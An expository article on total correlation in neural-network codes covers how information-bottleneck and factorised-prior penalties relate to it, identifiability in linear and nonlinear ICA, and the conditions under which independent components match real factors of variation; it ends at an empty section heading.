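# Total correlation in learned representations and how information-bottleneck penalties bound it

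## What total correlation measures in a code

Total correlation measures how strongly a group of random variables depend on one another. It is zero when the variables are independent, and it grows as some become more predictable from the rest. Satosi Watanabe introduced it in 1960.

In machine learning, the variables are usually the components of a learned code. The code is a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, zₙ) that a neural network computes from an input x, such as a photograph, and that later layers or users work with in place of the input. Researchers have tried to train networks to produce codes whose components are close to independent, partly in the hope that each component will then follow one separate property of the data, though this happens only under certain conditions. A common method is to add an information-bottleneck penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If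 the penalty has the right form, it is at least as large as the total correlation, so a small penalty guarantees a small total correlation.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable X with discrete values is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2) or about 0.693 nats (with natural logarithms), and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is also, up to rounding, the shortest possible average length of a message that reports the value of X. The joint entropy H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair (X,Y), and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

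For real-valued variables, an integral replaces the sum, and the result is called differential entropy. Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it can be negative, and changing the unit of a length from centimetres to millimetres raises it by log 10. These defects cancel in the differences of entropies used below.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same values:

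KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log(p/q)],

where E_p is the average over draws from p. It is the extra message length, on average, when a sender designs the messages for q but the values come from p. It is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average, under p, is at most 1. Hence −KL(p ‖ q) ≤ log 1 = 0, with equality only when p and q are the same distribution.

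Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = KL(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The last form is perhaps the easiest to read: it is the amount by which knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X.

### The encoder and the code distribution

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input x into a code z. In most work on this subject, the encoder is noisy. For each input it gives a distribution p(z|x), often a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network computes separately for each component, and z is a random draw from that distribution. Without noise, a continuous code usually carries infinite information about a continuous input, because a real number has unlimited digits. Noise makes the information finite by limiting the code's precision.

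If one draws an input at random from the data and then draws a code for it, the code follows the code distribution

p(z) = E_x[p(z|x)],

which papers on autoencoders call the "aggregated posterior". The input information, meaning the mutual information between input and code, compares each input's own distribution with this average: I(x;z) = E_x[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))].

Total correlation is a property of p(z), the distribution of codes across the whole data set, not of p(z|x), the distribution for a single input. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ both record the brightness of an image, each with its own independent noise. For any one image the two components are independent, since only the noise varies. Across the data set they rise and fall together because some images are brighter than others, so the total correlation is well above zero. An encoder with independent noise in every component therefore does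 not guarantee an independent code. Total correlation is also hard to compute, because the value of p(z) at a single point is an average over every possible input. *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) describes p(z) as often incomputable.

### The information bottleneck and the variational autoencoder

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal x while keeping what matters in it, which they defined as information about a second variable y. In their example, x is speech and y is its transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave but preserves the words. They look for a noisy encoder that minimises I(z;x) − βI(z;y), where the first term penalises detail about the input and the second rewards information about y. At β = 0 the best code maps everything to a single point, and as β grows without limit the code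 becomes arbitrarily detailed. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of the field, uses the data processing inequality, I(z;y) ≤ I(x;y), to show that no code can contain more information about y than the input does. Later papers usually write the objective as H(y|z) + βI(z;x), where β multiplies the compression term. Dividing the original objective by its β and adding the constant H(y) gives this form, so a large β in the 1999 paper corresponds to a small β today. In practice, the first term of the later form is the ordinary classification loss. The second contains p(z), which is hard to compute, so researchers commonly replace it with a simple reference distribution r(z). This is called a factorised prior if it is a product with one factor per component of z. The bottleneck penalty is then β times the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) over inputs.

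Diederik Kingma and Max Welling derived nearly the same loss from approximate Bayesian inference when they introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE has an encoder and a decoder, which is a second network trained to reconstruct x from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the average KL divergence from p(z|x) to a prior r(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent components. After training, one can generate a new example by decoding a code drawn from the prior. Achille and Soatto derive the VAE loss from the bottleneck objective by taking reconstruction of the input as the task. The divergence has a weight of 1 in the Bayesian derivation, but practitioners often use other weights, which the bottleneck derivation explains.

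### Two formulas for one quantity

The total correlation of a code is

TC(z) = KL(p(z) ‖ ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ)) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z).

Here p(zᵢ) is the marginal of component i, the distribution of its values across the data, ignoring the other components. If a table has one row per input and one column per component, shuffling each column separately gives a picture of the product of the marginals. Each column keeps its distribution of values, but the shuffling removes any dependence between columns. Total correlation is the divergence from the original table's distribution to the shuffled table's distribution.

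The two formulas agree because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The divergence is the average of log p(z) − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ) under p(z). The average of log p(z) is −H(z), and the average of each −log p(zᵢ) is H(zᵢ). The same steps work for continuous codes with differential entropies. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets the second formula as the expected number of nats that a sender saves by encoding all the variables together instead of one at a time.

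A more careful definition covers distributions with no density. Austin (2018), in *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures*, sorts the values of each variable into finitely many bins, computes Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z) for the binned variables, and takes the supremum over all ways of binning. The supremum is infinite if one continuous component is an exact copy of another, because the number of digits they share grows without limit as the bins get finer. A noiseless network with a redundant unit can therefore produce a code with infinite total correlation, which is one more reason authors prefer noisy encoders.

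Total correlation has several names. Garner called it multivariate constraint in 1962. Studeny and Vejnarova (1998) call it multiinformation in *The multiinformation function as a tool for measuring stochastic dependence*. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) report in *Multivariate information measures* that other papers call it "integration" and "spatial stochastic interaction". Machine-learning authors sometimes call it "multivariate mutual information", which can be confused with co-information, a different quantity that also extends mutual information to three or more variables but can be negative.

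The word "disentangled" has two meanings. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) calls a code disentangled when TC(z) = 0. Other papers use the word to mean that each component follows one factor of variation, a property of the data that can change on its own. A code can meet either condition without the other. Neither meaning is related to quantum entanglement, since the variables are ordinary random variables and the dependence between them is statistical.

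### What changes total correlation and what leaves it alone

Since total correlation is a KL divergence, it is never negative, and it is zero only when p(z) equals the product of its marginals, which is the definition of independence. For two components the formula is the one for mutual information. With more components, mutual information reappears through the chain rule. The joint entropy splits as H(z) = H(z₁) + H(z₂|z₁) + H(z₃|z₁,z₂) + …, and subtracting this from the sum of the marginal entropies gives

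TC(z) = I(z₂;z₁) + I(z₃;z₁,z₂) + … + I(zₙ;z₁,…,zₙ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the earlier components carry about the next one. Reordering the components can change the terms but not their sum. No term is negative, so adding a component never lowers the total. Austin also uses the rule to show that the total correlation lies between m and (n − 1)m, where m is the largest amount of information that the rest of the code carries about any single component. So one component that the others predict well is enough to keep the total correlation high.

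Components can also go into groups. Split the code into two blocks A and B. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves that

TC(z) = TC(A) + TC(B) + I(A;B)

by multiplying and dividing by p(A)p(B) inside the logarithm. Suppose that three components jointly describe an object's position, in some tangled way, and two others describe its colour. If position and colour are independent in the data, I(A;B) is zero, and all of the total correlation lies inside the blocks. The single number TC(z) does not reveal this, but the split does.

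Total correlation does not change when each component zᵢ is separately replaced by fᵢ(zᵢ), where fᵢ is smooth and invertible. The joint density and the product of the marginals are both multiplied by 1/|fᵢ′(zᵢ)| for every component, so these factors cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives this proof for two variables, and the same argument works for any number. Total correlation is therefore the same whether a component records size in centimetres, in inches or on a logarithmic scale.

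Austin proves that if each component zᵢ determines a new variable yᵢ, then TC(y) ≤ TC(z). Rounding a component or clipping its negative values to zero therefore cannot increase total correlation. Adding independent noise to each component cannot increase it either, because pairing each zᵢ with its own noise source creates no new dependence, and each pair determines the noisy component. A code that is constant or consists only of independent noise for every input has zero total correlation but is useless, so low total correlation is only of interest in a code that still carries information about x.

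Maps that mix components are another matter, and they can move total correlation in either direction. If x has independent components and y = Mx for an invertible matrix M, a formula in *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) gives

TC(y) = Σᵢ H(yᵢ) − Σᵢ H(xᵢ) − ½ log|MᵀM|,

with differential entropies throughout. Take two independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1, so that their joint distribution fills a square. Each has a differential entropy of zero. Rotate the square by 45 degrees. A rotation does not change volume, so the last term vanishes. Each new component has a triangular distribution with a differential entropy of ½ − ½ ln 2, about 0.153 nats, and the total correlation is now 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307 nats. The dependence is plain from the shape: near a corner of the tilted square, one coordinate takes an extreme value and leaves the other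 almost no room.

Two independent Gaussians with equal variance have a round joint distribution. Rotating it leaves it unchanged, so the total correlation stays at zero at every angle. Kraskov and colleagues point out that, as a result, searching for independent components in a mixture of Gaussian signals has no unique answer, so it can't identify the original signals.

When a map mixes only two components, total correlation changes by the same amount as the mutual information between those two, regardless of the other components. Kraskov and colleagues applied this to an eight-channel recording of the heartbeats of a pregnant woman and her fetus, which a standard algorithm had already separated into supposedly independent channels. They rotated one pair of channels at a time, lowering the estimated total correlation from 1.782 to 1.160 nats without estimating the full eight-dimensional quantity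 at each step. Two channels remained strongly dependent at the end, and Kraskov and colleagues concluded that the recording was not a simple linear mixture of independent sources.

### Three bits with no dependent pair

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent fair bits and let z₃ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The possible codes are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability ¼. Every pair of bits is independent, because all four combinations of their values are equally likely, but any two bits determine the third. Each bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and the four equally likely codes have a joint entropy of 2 bits. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the value that Timme and colleagues list for this system. In the chain rule, the first term is zero and the second, the information that z₁ and z₂ together carry about z₃, is 1 bit.

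Testing the components of a code in pairs can miss dependence among them, and so can testing any larger subset smaller than the whole code. For example, take n − 1 independent fair bits and add one that records whether their sum is odd. Any n − 1 of the n bits are independent, but the total correlation of all n is 1 bit.

### Gaussian codes

For jointly Gaussian components total correlation has a closed form. The differential entropy of an n-dimensional Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ is ½ log[(2πe)ⁿ det Σ]. The marginal entropies add up to the same expression with the product of the variances in place of det Σ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

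TC(z) = ½(log ∏ᵢ σᵢ² − log det Σ) = −½ log det R,

where R is the correlation matrix. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) derives the formula from entropies in this way, and *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gets it directly from the KL divergence between two Gaussians. Statisticians had met the expression in another role. As *Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant* (2026) notes, −log det of the sample correlation matrix, times a multiple of the sample size, is the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether Gaussian variables are independent.

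With two components and correlation r the determinant is 1 − r². For r = 0.5,

TC = −½ ln(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.144 nats,

or about 0.21 bits. The scale is far from linear in r. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83 and 0.99 gives 1.96, and the value goes to infinity as r approaches 1. Small correlations also add up across a wide code. Ten Gaussian components in which every pair has a correlation of only 0.1 have a total correlation of about 0.153 nats, slightly more than the single pair with r = 0.5. A raw value of total correlation is hard to judge without the number of components beside it.

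The formula applies when the code distribution p(z) is Gaussian. A Gaussian encoder does not guarantee this, because p(z) combines many small Gaussians, one for each input, and their sum can have almost any shape, including separate clusters.

### Covariance and dual total correlation

Covariance measures only linear dependence. Each pair of the three XOR bits has zero covariance. The two coordinates of the tilted square also have zero covariance, although their total correlation is 0.307 nats. Independent components always have zero covariance (when it exists), but the converse holds for jointly Gaussian variables and not in general.

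Applied to a code's covariance matrix, the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on the total correlation if every marginal is Gaussian. The marginal entropies are then the Gaussian ones, and no joint distribution with the same covariance has a higher entropy than the Gaussian. Kraskov and colleagues claimed that the bound holds for any marginals, but *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) retracts that claim and shows that a useful lower bound needs the marginal distributions as well as the covariance. This is because stretching a single component unevenly can change its linear correlations without changing the mutual information.

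Dual total correlation, which Te Sun Han introduced in the 1970s, is a closer relative. It starts from the joint entropy and removes the part that belongs to each component alone:

DTC(z) = H(z) − Σᵢ H(zᵢ | all the other components).

Like total correlation, dual total correlation is never negative, is zero only when the components are independent, and equals mutual information when there are two components. With three or more components, the two measures can differ. The values below are in bits. Timme and colleagues give the values for the first two systems, and those for the third follow from the definitions.

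| Three-bit system | Total correlation | Dual total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 |
| A fair bit, a copy of it, and a constant | 1 | 1 |
| A fair bit and two copies of it | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same total correlation but different structures. In one, the dependence appears only when all three bits are considered together, while in the other it lies in a single pair. Total correlation also grows with each added copy of a variable. It is n − 1 bits for n copies of one fair bit, while the dual total correlation stays at 1 bit as copies are added.

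Austin extends the contrast to codes with many components. If total correlation is small relative to the number of components n, the distribution is close to a product distribution, meaning that a draw from one can be turned into a draw from the other by changing, on average, a small fraction of the components. A small dual total correlation also allows mixtures of product distributions, since a mixture of k of them has a dual total correlation of at most log k. For data that fall into two clusters, with independent components inside each cluster, the dual total correlation is therefore at most ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), however many components the code has. The total correlation can grow with every component that helps to tell the clusters apart.

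For work on learned codes, the practical difference between total correlation and its dual is algebraic. Total correlation is a single KL divergence from the code distribution to the product of its marginals, and *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (2018) points out that the dual has no such form. A bottleneck penalty with a factorised prior is an average of KL divergences to a product distribution, so it can be compared with total correlation term by term.

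## Why independent components might be separate features, and when they are not

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems recode their input to reduce its redundancy, the part of a message that a receiver could predict from the rest. Neighbouring points of an image usually have similar brightness, so nerve fibres that each carried the brightness of one point would send nearly the same signal. Barlow later gave a second reason for reducing redundancy, which is that it helps with learning. An animal needs to notice when two events coincide more often than they would by chance, so it needs to know how often they would coincide by chance. If the components of its code are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so n binary components require only n probabilities instead of a table of 2ⁿ.

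In 1989 Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison turned the idea into a rule that selects, among reversible codes, the one with the smallest sum of component entropies. All reversible codes of the same discrete data have the same joint entropy H(z), so minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising total correlation.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation (1992) was an early way to train a neural network towards this goal. For each component of the code, a small network learns to predict its value from all the others, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, count it among the early work on disentangling without labels. With ideal predictors, and with success measured in nats, the encoder would be minimising Σᵢ I(zᵢ; all the other components). It follows from the definitions that this sum equals total correlation plus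 dual total correlation, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, aren't quite right to give it as another way to write total correlation. For the three XOR bits, the sum is 3 bits and total correlation is 1 bit. The sum and total correlation each reach zero only when the components are independent, so minimising either has the same ideal solution.

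So far nothing requires the components to match anything in the world. That step needs an assumption about the data, namely that a few factors of variation, such as the position, size and colour of an object, vary independently and together produce x. Suppose that each component of the code depends on a single factor, with no two components sharing one, plus noise of its own. The components are then functions of separate independent variables, so they are independent too, and TC(z) = 0. It follows that a code with positive total correlation has failed to isolate the factors: some component mixes them, or two components follow the same one. (If the factors themselves vary together in the data, this inference breaks down.)

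People who train a network to minimise total correlation rely on the converse, that a code with independent components recovers the factors. Whether it does depends on how the factors combine to produce the data.

### Linear mixtures

The converse is nearly true when the mixing is linear. Let x = As, where s is a list of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. For example, several sensors might each record a different weighted sum of the same signals. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear map y = Bx that makes the components of y as close to independent as possible. If at most one source is Gaussian, then y has independent components only when BA is a permutation matrix times a diagonal one. Each component of y is then one of the sources, possibly rescaled or with its sign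 flipped, and the sources may come out in any order. Minimizing total correlation cannot determine the order or scale, because total correlation does not depend on either. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the proof to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

Covariances alone cannot determine the matrix A. The covariance matrix of n signals has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, while A has n² unknown entries. A linear map can always "whiten" the signals, making them uncorrelated with unit variance, but any rotation of whitened signals is also white. This leaves n(n − 1)/2 unknowns, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation. Principal component analysis (PCA), which works from covariances, resolves this ambiguity by ordering directions by variance, and Comon describes it as imposing independence only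 up to second order.

The tilted square shows what total correlation adds. Take two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3 so that the variance is 1, and rotate them by an angle θ. Their covariance matrix is the identity at every angle. Each rotated component is a sum of two uniform variables with widths proportional to cos θ and sin θ, and working out its entropy gives

TC(θ) = tan θ + 2 ln cos θ, for θ from 0 to 45 degrees.

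Total correlation is zero at the original axes, about 0.08 nats at 5 degrees and 0.26 nats at 22.5 degrees. It peaks at 45 degrees, at the tilted square's 0.307 nats. Its slope is (1 − tan θ)², which is positive at every angle from zero up to 45 degrees, so a search that starts in this range and rotates the axes to reduce total correlation ends at the sources. For two Gaussian sources with equal variance, total correlation is zero at every angle, so the search has nothing to reduce.

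The difference comes from the marginal entropies. A rotation does not change the joint entropy, so minimising total correlation over rotations means minimising Σᵢ H(yᵢ). The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, and sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Minimising the sum of marginal entropies therefore favours the least Gaussian directions, which are the unmixed ones. Li and colleagues list seeking non-Gaussian directions as one of two main strategies in linear ICA, the other being to minimise mutual information between the estimated sources.

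Independence can identify the sources up to order and sign when one of them is Gaussian, but not when two are. Let y = Us, where U is orthogonal and both s and y have independent components. The log-density of y is then a sum of one-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. This matrix equals U diag(d₁, …, dₙ) Uᵀ, where dᵢ is the second derivative of log p(sᵢ). For a non-Gaussian source, dᵢ changes from point to point, and one can pick a point at which all n values differ. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to order and sign, so U can only permute the sources and flip their signs. A Gaussian source has a constant dᵢ, but if there is only one, the other values can still be chosen to differ from it. Two Gaussian sources with unit variance both have dᵢ = −1 everywhere, so any rotation between them keeps the matrix diagonal.

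Linearity is a strong assumption. For example, an image is not a weighted sum of an object's position and its size. In the heartbeat recording that Kraskov and colleagues analysed, two channels stayed dependent after every rotation.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Now let x = f(s), where f is any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that infinitely many codes then have independent components, and that these codes differ in nontrivial ways. Their 1999 journal paper is the usual reference for the result.

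The construction goes back to Darmois. Keep the first observed variable as it is, z₁ = x₁, and define the second component as

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

the rank of x₂ among all the values of the second variable that occur together with this x₁. For every value of x₁ the rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so z₂ is independent of z₁. With more variables one continues in the same way, ranking each variable given all the earlier ones. The result has zero total correlation and, since every step is reversible, it keeps all the information in x.

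Two neighbouring pixels whose brightnesses are jointly Gaussian with unit variance and correlation 0.9 have a total correlation of 0.83 nats. Up to a rescaling, the construction gives z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.9x₁)/0.436. These components are exactly independent, but z₁ is just the first pixel, and starting from the second pixel would also have given independent components. One can also apply another invertible map to the data before ranking, so almost any smooth function of the data can serve as an "independent component". Making the sources non-Gaussian does not remove this ambiguity, because rescaling each component separately can give it any continuous distribution.

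Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version aimed at disentangling in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The theorem first appeared in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If z has at least two components and its density is the product of its marginals, then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

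The proof builds f in three steps:

1. Replace each component by its rank, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then stretch it into a standard Gaussian. Each component changes separately, so nothing mixes.
2. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Every component now depends on all the others, but independent standard Gaussians look the same after any rotation.
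3. Undo the first step, again one component at a time, which restores the original distribution.

Suppose position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the curved rotation is by 45 degrees. An object with position 0.9 and size 0.5 becomes the pair (0.82, 0.82). If its size increases to 0.9 and its position stays the same, the pair becomes (0.50, 0.97). Both new variables change with size, yet across the whole data set they are uniform and independent, just as position and size are. Their total correlation is therefore zero, whereas the straight 45-degree rotation of the square raised it to 0.307 nats.

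A decoder that applies the inverse of f to the new variables and then draws the object produces the same images with the same frequencies. No method can determine from the images alone which pair of variables produced them. If a method's code matches position and size, it is entangled with respect to the new variables, and vice versa. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the problem remains even with infinite data.

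The theorem applies to the bottleneck penalty as well as to total correlation. A KL divergence does not change when the same invertible map is applied to both distributions, and f leaves a factorised prior unchanged if that prior has the same distribution as z. So if the encoder can produce noise with any distribution, the codes z and f(z) have the same penalty and carry the same amount of information about the input.

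Locatello and colleagues' result concerns arbitrary generative models, and they point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, in both the model and the data, since a preference only helps if it suits the process that made the data. Linear ICA, for example, considers only linear maps, which excludes the curved f, and it works on data that are linear mixtures.

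### Independent codes with factors missing

An independent code can fail by mixing features or by leaving out information about the input. In the extreme case, the encoder draws z from the factorised prior regardless of the input, so the code is pure noise. Kim and Mnih use this case to show that low total correlation is "necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling", and therefore stress the need to control for reconstruction error.

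Partial versions of the same failure are harder to spot. If position, size and orientation vary independently, a code for position and size alone has zero total correlation and no mixing, but it has lost the orientation. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE whose code for simple two-dimensional shapes captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale but omitted orientation. It still scored 100% on the disentanglement measure then in use (with the shape factor left out of the test), because that measure's classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

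Whether units are dependent is also a separate question from how many concepts each unit serves. In the position-and-size example, the new variables are independent although each mixes two concepts. Conversely, two units can each follow a single concept and still be dependent because the concepts tend to occur together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. This estimate is about how many concepts a neuron serves, so even if it is right, the total correlation of those neurons could be high or low.

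### Noise that picks out axes

Variational autoencoders often separate features better than the impossibility theorem might suggest. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced part of this to the noise in almost every encoder, which programmers make independent in each component for convenience. With a standard Gaussian prior, the ideal VAE loss does not change if one rotates the code and lets the decoder undo the rotation, so in principle the loss has no preferred axes. But rotating independent noise usually makes it correlated across components, and the symmetry breaks because these encoders cannot produce correlated noise.

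The preference for some rotations of the code over others comes from how noise passes through the decoder. The penalty is roughly −½ log σᵢ² for each component the code uses, where σᵢ² is the noise variance, so fixing the total penalty fixes the product of the variances. Suppose the decoder is linear and has two columns, c₁ and c₂, which describe how much each component moves the output. The noise then adds an average squared error of σ₁²|c₁|² + σ₂²|c₂|². If the variances must multiply to 1, this error is smallest when the component with the longer column gets less noise, and its minimum is 2|c₁||c₂|. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. For a given area, the product of the lengths, and therefore the minimum error, is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

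Rolínek and colleagues consider a decoder that sends (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Its columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3, so the smallest error is 2√150, about 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the smallest error, to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so the best rotation would lower the error slightly, to 2√134, or about 23.2. For nonlinear decoders, they prove that, under their approximations, the noise-induced error is lowest when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) are perpendicular at every data point.

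As a control, they also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise. On dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes with known factors, the ordinary β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with correlated noise scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder without noise. On data made by embedding a flat square linearly in three dimensions, the β-VAE scored 0.99 with independent noise and 0.71 with correlated noise.

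The control is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters. It is weaker evidence that independence is the cause, because the mechanism selects directions by how much they change the output, as PCA does, and Rolínek and colleagues say that it does not directly encourage independent components. The mechanism also cannot separate two factors that have equal effects. Moving a round blob sideways changes the pixels by as much as moving it up, and the two changes are perpendicular, so at any one point the diagonal directions would work equally well. A score of 0.33 is also far from full separation.

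### Auxiliary variables

Another approach is to observe a variable u along with each x, such as a time segment, a subject's identity or a class label. Suppose the distributions of the factors change with u, but the factors remain independent for each value of u. We can then require zero total correlation within each value of u, a much stronger constraint than zero total correlation overall.

Even Gaussian sources become separable when their variances change by different factors between time segments. For example, two sources might both have unit variance in one segment and variances of 4 and 1 in another. In the first segment, every rotation gives independent components. In the second, a 45-degree rotation gives components with correlation 0.6 and a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), about 0.22 nats. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, have zero total correlation in both segments.

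Hyvärinen and co-authors developed the nonlinear theory, and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues brought it to variational autoencoders in 2020. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists the main assumptions of the 2020 result: a prior from the exponential family whose parameters depend on u, and a decoder that never maps two codes to the same output. According to *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), the factors can then be recovered up to a separate transformation of each component, if the family of distributions is rich enough.

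In the simplest case, the log-density of factor i in group u is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u)qᵢ(sᵢ) plus a constant, where only λᵢ changes between groups. The log-density of x is the sum of these terms plus the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant, which reflects how the mixing stretches space. Subtract the log-density of one group from that of another. The determinant and the bᵢ terms are the same in both groups, so they cancel, leaving

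Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant.

Two models that fit the data equally well must give the same value for this expression in every group. If there are more groups than factors, and the groups vary enough, then the qᵢ of one model must be linear combinations of the qᵢ of the other. This reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one, and further assumptions remove the remaining mixture. The result determines only qᵢ(sᵢ), not sᵢ itself, so if qᵢ is the square, for example, the sign of the factor is lost.

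The approach also covers cases where low overall total correlation would be the wrong target. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example with two signals that both depend on an angle u, each with its own noise. The true signals are dependent because they share u, so ordinary ICA, which looks for independent components, cannot recover them exactly from their mixture. They are independent given u. The paper's method gives each signal its own auxiliary variable instead of a shared one.

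Someone has to supply the variable u, and it has to alter the factors in sufficiently varied ways. Sometimes u is easy to obtain. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* uses only the knowledge of which recorded trajectories came from the same physical system. A collection of unlabelled photographs may have no such variable.

### Restrictions on how factors act

Researchers who have only x can instead restrict the mixing function, and some do so informally through the design of the network. Li and colleagues train a deep network to minimise total correlation directly, but acknowledge that without further constraints the estimated sources may look independent without being unique. Across 90 simulated trials with three source images, their estimates had an average spatial similarity of 0.89 to the true sources, against 0.84 for the best of eleven linear methods. This result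 is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all data but not success on particular data. However, the theory gives no reason to expect the same network to succeed on other data.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) defines factors as variables that move the output in perpendicular directions, so that the columns of the generator's Jacobian are orthogonal at every point. Rolínek and colleagues found that VAEs favour this same property. Simon and colleagues prove that if the factors are also independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then they are unique up to order and a separate rescaling of each. The theorem also requires that the generator be invertible and very smooth, and that interactions between factors already be visible when the factors are varied one at a time.

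Comon's condition on Gaussian sources reappears in a nonlinear setting. Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility result, though one can equally read it as supplying the kind of bias Locatello and colleagues asked for. The curved rotation of position and size still exists, but the columns of its decoder are no longer perpendicular, so that decoder is outside the permitted class.

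Real factors do not always meet the condition, and how often they do is an open question. Most people would call the brightness of a lamp and the brightness of the wall behind an object separate factors, but both change many of the same pixels in the same direction, so their columns are not perpendicular.

Simon and colleagues extend the theory to dependent factors, using the position of a ball on a field as an example. The position can be given in Cartesian coordinates or as distance and angle from the centre, and the Jacobian has perpendicular columns in both systems. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent and the polar ones are not, so minimising total correlation selects the Cartesian pair. On a circular field, minimising total correlation selects the polar pair instead, because distance and angle are independent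 while the Cartesian coordinates have a total correlation of ln π − 1, about 0.145 nats. Simon and colleagues replace independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values be possible. On the rectangular field, this favours the Cartesian coordinates however often the ball visits each spot.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) drops the assumption of statistical independence. Its simplest criterion is that different factors act on different pixels. A factor can have several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object. Suppose that the true factors meet this criterion and that none of them splits further into parts with separate pixels. If a learned decoder reproduces the data and has the right number of blocks of components, each acting on separate pixels, then its blocks must match the factors one to one, under mild conditions on the range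 of the factors. A weaker criterion allows overlaps such as shadows and partial occlusion, as long as no factor's pixels lie wholly inside another's. Its theorem needs additional conditions, including that the learned decoder has no more pixel-to-component links than the true generator.

These theorems hold for almost any distribution of the factors, including dependent ones. For example, two cars that usually drive in convoy are still two factors because they occupy different pixels. A code that correctly gives each car its own block has positive total correlation, so a penalty strong enough to remove the dependence would push the code away from that solution.

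## The proof that a factorised prior bounds total correlation

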